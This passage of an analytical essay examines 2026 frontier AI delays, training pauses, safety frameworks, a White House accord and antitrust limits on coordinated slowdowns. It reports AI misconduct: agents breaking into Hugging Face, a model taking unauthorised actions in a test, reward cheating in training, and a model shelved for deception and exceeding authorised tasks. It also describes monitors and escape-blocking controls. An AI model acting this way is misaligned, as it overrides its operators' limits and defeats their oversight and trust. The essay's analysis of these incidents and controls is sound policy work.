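The number of incidents is a poor basis for ranking developers. A company that runs more tests, monitors them closely and publishes what it finds will report more incidents than one that does none of these. How a company behaves after an incident is more informative, including how soon it tells the victim and whether its first explanation survives investigation. Anthropic's letter counts against the company on the second point, though its later assessment counts in its favour.

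The incidents also show a limit of the safety ratings. The institute gave the four companies grades from C+ to D+, but it stopped collecting evidence in June, before any of them had disclosed these break-ins. Companies with better grades still had incidents. The more careful companies may have had fewer or less harmful ones than they would otherwise have had, but no comparison exists that could confirm this.

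### What six developers can prove

Anthropic shows that a developer can make some sacrifices for safety and still reach the frontier. But one success is weak evidence of how likely that outcome is. By the usual statistical standard, it is compatible with any chance of success above about 5 per cent. People also discuss Anthropic because it succeeded, and a cautious start-up that ran out of money in 2022 would be unlikely to appear in a safety index.

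The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution either. Anthropic differs from xAI in its staff, age, customers and focus on programming. Its reputation for safety may have attracted researchers and businesses, in which case caution recovered some of its cost. Its success may equally have come from good coding models that would have sold as well without the filters. Six developers are too few to separate these explanations, particularly since they hire each other's staff, buy from the same suppliers and react to each other's releases.

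The caution tested here was also modest. Anthropic has kept pace while using safeguards that add about 1 per cent to its computing costs, and after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. Giving a third of its compute to safety, or waiting until outsiders could rule out misalignment, would be a much harder test of whether a cautious developer can keep pace, but none of the six has done either.

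## What happened when developers slowed down

The slowdowns developers have tried were much smaller. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models and paused some of their training for weeks, and both called for a way to slow down together with their competitors. Most of what outsiders know about these episodes comes from the companies themselves, which have explained the reasons for the delays more fully than the cost.

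### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety frameworks that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows this if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Before relaxing anything, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

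Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 made a similar allowance. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the risk. It promised that it would then admit how high the risk was and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

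The argument about added risk is strongest for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second. The argument is weak for models that might escape control, since each one adds a separate chance of disaster.

The two February 2026 conditions also make a delay unlikely. A developer in second place never has to stop, and a leader can continue if it judges the risk to be low. In August, Anthropic judged the risk to be low.

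### Five delays in 2026

| Start | Developer | What it held back | How long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General sale of Claude Mythos Preview | Newer models were on the market by June | OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which also had much better cyber skills |
| June | Anthropic, under government export controls | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 20 days | OpenAI had to delay part of its GPT-5.6 release |
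| Summer | OpenAI | Some training | 2 weeks | Anthropic also paused |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November |

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks, so the restriction gave defenders about five months at most.

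Keeping Mythos Preview off general sale had no visible effect on Anthropic's sales. Annualised revenue rose by more than half between the end of March and May. It might have grown faster if the model had been on general sale, but Anthropic was renting large amounts of extra compute that spring and may not have had enough to serve the model widely.

The second delay gives some idea of what a delay costs, though it was involuntary and so isn't evidence of Anthropic's caution. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. Some customers may have left because of the suspension, though Mowshowitz doesn't list it among the likely causes of the slower growth that followed. OpenAI also had less chance to profit than it would have had from a voluntary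 pause by Anthropic, because officials soon restricted GPT-5.6 as well.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face during the summer. Anthropic paused some of its own training for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating.

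OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It has also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, one of the few figures either company has given for the resources these changes required.

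The pauses probably had little effect on capability. At the frontier's recent pace on Epoch's index, stopping all progress for two weeks would set a developer back about half a point, and four weeks would set it back about one point. Outsiders couldn't detect a difference that small, because it is well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. The financial cost may also have been modest. Anthropic was spending about $770 million a week on compute and infrastructure, so leaving a tenth of that idle for four weeks would have wasted about $300 million. But Anthropic was renting extra compute on short contracts that quarter, so it could probably have used the idle chips to serve customers.

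OpenAI's framework should have made the decision more predictable. The company has pledged that if a model reaches its "critical" risk level, it will pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that threshold. OpenAI didn't confirm this, but it did deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model involved, which it described as a research prototype. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

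OpenAI acted earlier, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The next day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

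This is better evidence of caution than a pause after a break-in, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model, though it was also under heavy scrutiny by then. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the summer's break-ins. GPT-6.2 Astra probably came out one or two months after the planned release. OpenAI said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but it has published no estimate of lost sales. Anthropic set the record on Epoch's index that month, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.1 would have changed the ranking.

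### From a June essay to a White House accord

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. According to Fortune (2026), the essay's main evidence was that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American).

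Anthropic expected to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone would only change which company led. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists what a joint pause would need: several well-resourced developers willing to take part, a way for each to confirm that the others had stopped, agreed conditions for starting and ending the pause, and a body to oversee it. None of these existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) refers to the institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a similar pause but was ignored by developers.

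Seven weeks later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They said the world lacked the tools to slow automated AI development and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

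Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
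2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei explained that he had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This weakens one reason for staying at the frontier, since a developer doesn't need to build stronger models quickly for safety research if its researchers can spend years studying today's. It might still want stronger models in order to find new dangers or influence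 policy.

Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to give evaluators the same access. Musk replied that "Dario is right". Parekh adds that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also supported Amodei, but that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown, had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outside auditor check it again, and have a board committee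 receive the reports and make sure staff fix any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord doesn't limit the speed of development or create any legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking or had promised to take some of the steps. The reported terms include no penalty for a company that fails an audit. They also don't appear to stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, and Bennett and colleagues' study of vehicle testing suggests that this practice could spread. The accord says that laws might eventually be appropriate. Amodei called it "a start", but Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth.

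Anthropic then had to tell investors in its S-1 how this affected its business. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators unilaterally but still won't slow down on its own. He also interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan, since Anthropic says it will lose to competitors without it. Amodei had written in September that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

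In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) tries to resolve that conflict through law. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but gives no total for either.

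### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, so rarely help customers that courts treat them as illegal *per se* and hear no justification for them. For example, three airlines that agreed to cancel a tenth of their flights couldn't defend themselves by proving that accidents had fallen.

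Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this to AI. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could treat it as a limit on output. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
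3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly developers commit to pausing. If each decides for itself, under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

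Written commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause effective, but they also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers sustain restraint by watching each other and responding to broken promises, and a court might see the same arrangement as a way to run a cartel.

Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages worth three times the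 loss.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. By Felstead's account of the law, the subscribers need to show more than that the executives share an opinion. Altman's prompt reply to Amodei could help them, but he promised to match Amodei on access for evaluators, which doesn't limit output. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 ten days after the lawsuit, but that would support the subscribers' case only if they could connect it to a promise between the companies.

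Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without breaking the law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Amodei wanted governments to permit the talks, but not necessarily to take part. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so no equivalent is available there. Altman said safety work needn't wait for a waiver.

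They may both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of work. Developers can admit evaluators, improve monitoring or withhold a model on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they used only models already released, possibly for fear of regulators. A binding limit on speed would require developers to coordinate, and Amodei himself calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

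In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views on an antitrust exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they asked the public to comment on new ones. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before carrying it out.

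Federal guidance would suit talks about tests, incidents and safety methods. It would give less protection to a joint pause, because it doesn't bind state attorneys general or prevent private customers from suing. Congress could go further by amending a law that protects joint research but currently excludes agreements to limit output. It could also copy an exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he admits that no such law seems close. Amodei's proposed speed limits would avoid the antitrust problem in the same way.

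### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics suspect these calls serve the companies making them. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale only days before the June essay. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company winning the race help decide how fast the race goes.

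The suspicion has an economic basis. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion a year on R&D compute, largely because the others do. If they all agree to spend a quarter less, each saves $2.5 billion and none loses customers to the other two, but customers wait longer for better models. The companies gain the same amount whether they wanted safety or profit, so a court can't rely on their stated motives. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

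In August, the leading companies and the government agreed at the White House on a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a related complaint from smaller laboratories, which were unhappy with the secrecy. Keeping the rules private prevents companies that haven't seen them from preparing for them.

But a slowdown can also cost the leaders their advantage. If they developed at half speed, a follower four months behind and working at full speed would catch up in eight months. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the existing order. Amodei's plan lies between these cases. Coordination among democracies would bind American developers first and leave Chinese ones free, but he also wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of chips.

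Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the developer with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it for that purpose. Howard claimed that the frontier then couldn't advance, but a close rival could use the leader's model to build a better one. The rule would narrow the gap between developers more reliably than it would slow them, and Howard, who opposes a slowdown, might well prefer that.

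Felstead accepts the critics' worry about collusion and opposes any general exemption from antitrust law. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide collusion. One condition could be that companies discuss dangerous abilities but never prices, customers or release dates. Independent evaluators would help, though *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of them to banking supervisors. Banks take supervisors seriously because the government can punish banks, but METR, an independent evaluator, has no power to punish AI companies.

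### How much waiting money can buy

Both developers that announced training pauses were among the richest in the industry. Before its share sale, Anthropic held enough cash to pay for about three years of compute and infrastructure at the third quarter's rate of spending, even with no revenue. Its pause lasted only several weeks, so lack of cash doesn't explain why it was so short. "Pacing the Frontier" blames "intense competitive pressure", and Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing to pause alone.

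Money probably made the short delays easier. A company with a month's cash would struggle to pay rent on idle chips or move 150 engineers away from products. But no poorly funded frontier developer is known to have tried a similar pause, so there is no comparison case. Funding may be necessary for a long delay, but it evidently isn't enough. Google, Meta and xAI could also have afforded a pause, but by 2 September only two leading developers had announced one.

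The source of the money may matter as well as the amount. On 29 September Altman said OpenAI would postpone its sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If Altman's explanation is sincere, he expects public shareholders to make delays harder. But private investors also want a return, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to postpone the sale.

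Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, which Karpf took as a sign of how serious its concern was. Investors still paid above the indicated price range in November, after two training pauses in the industry and repeated calls from Amodei for slower progress. This suggests that short delays and talk of a common rule don't frighten shareholders. It doesn't show how they would respond to a long delay by Anthropic alone, because the company's prospectus had given them little reason to expect one.
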